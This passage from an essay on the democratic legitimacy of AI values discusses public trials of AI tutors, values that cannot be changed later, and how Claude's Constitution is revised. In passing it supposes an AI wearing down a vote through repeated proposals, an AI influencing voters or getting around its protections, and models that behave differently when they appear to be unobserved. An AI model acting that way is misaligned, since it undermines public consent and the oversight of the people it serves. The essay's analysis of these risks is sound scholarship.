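| Who answers | Parents, teachers and other adults in districts chosen by lot, and pupils once they grow up. Similar districts without tutors provide a comparison. |
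| When | Before the trial, after one year, after five years, and when the first pupils turn 21. |
| With what information | The AI's reasons and its predictions, both published in advance; the results so far; and the opponents' best case. |
| What counts as failure | Fewer than half want to continue, overall or among those with independent sources, or two-thirds of any group that bears most of the cost want to stop. |
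| What happens then | The tutors stop and ordinary lessons resume. An inquiry asks why people refused. The AI may propose a changed version, but only twice. |

The exact thresholds are debatable, but the public body must set them before the trial begins. Otherwise a developer who disliked the result could argue for a lower pass mark. Similarly, the number of new versions is limited because an AI that could keep trying might eventually find one that passed by luck or by wearing people down.

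If the trial failed, the tutoring would stop, but that would not prove the AI's values were wrong. The inquiry might find that the tutors taught well but left children lonely, in which case a new version could bring the children together every afternoon. It might also find that parents in one district objected to their children sharing a tutor's lessons with immigrants, which would give the government no reason to change the lessons. Even if the trial succeeded, a majority's approval would not justify taking away a minority's basic liberties, so the government should not subject those liberties to a trial at all.

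The trial has to be reversible so that a refusal can change something. If the district has sold its schools by the time Ruth's daughter is 21, she can only express regret. Keeping schools open and teachers in practice would be expensive, and it still would not give a child her early years back. The trial should therefore start small and stop early if children are clearly suffering.

The test would also be slow. Edelman and colleagues complain that democratic feedback takes years or decades while technology changes quickly, and the AI tutors used in the first year would be long out of date after fifteen years. The public body could partly solve this by testing the principle that young children should learn mainly from an AI, since that principle might outlast many models. But each new model might apply it differently, so people would have to judge it again after any large change.

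### Values that nobody can change later

Nobody can run such a trial on values that an AI's builders have fixed permanently. Forethought describes how an institution might preserve those values. It could reset its AI to the original version whenever a hard question arose or, in an extreme case, prevent any philosophical inquiry that might lead to a change of mind.

The builders could still ask the people alive at the time, inform them well, and try out parts of the plan beforehand. Later generations could give their opinion but could not act on it. The builders would have only predicted their endorsement, however carefully. Rawls's parties also choose once and for all, but only in a thought experiment, so citizens who reject the result can still vote for something else.

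The builders might lock in as few of their values as possible. Forethought says one goal an AI could preserve is keeping future decisions democratic. If the builders locked in only that goal, each generation could reject the builders' other values. But an AI that guarded the elections could still influence the voters. The builders would also have to protect independent sources of information and people's freedom to live without the AI's advice, and trust that the AI would not find a way around these protections.

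### What Anthropic provides for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic published the document in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company expects some of its current thinking to look mistaken later and says it intends to revise the document as its understanding improves, so values that turn out badly in use can change.

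The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, objects that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of such changes or who must approve them. The Decoder reports that the company sought advice from outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier Claude models. Lawfare suggests that publishing such a detailed document invites users and the public to review it. Publication gives people some of the information they would need for Gabriel's test, but they can only comment. The stated plan for revision does not make any change depend on whether they still endorse the principles after using Claude.

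Claude's own endorsement of its constitution is probably weak evidence that the principles are good, even though the constitution lists several Claude models among its authors. Fortune (2026) explains that Claude uses these principles in training to criticize and revise its own answers. A model trained this way would probably express agreement with the principles whether or not they were good, much as Mina approved of her caste.

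A model's commitment could still matter for safety. *Artificial Persons* (2026) considers whether an AI could act from principles of justice, as Rawls expects citizens to, or could only behave as if it did. It suggests looking at the role of this distinction in Rawls's theory, which is to separate committed citizens from those who comply only when it suits them. Researchers could look for a similar difference by checking whether a model keeps to its principles when it could gain by breaking them and appears to be unobserved. If it does, people have more reason to rely on it, but they would still have to ask those affected, such as Ruth, what they think of the tutors.
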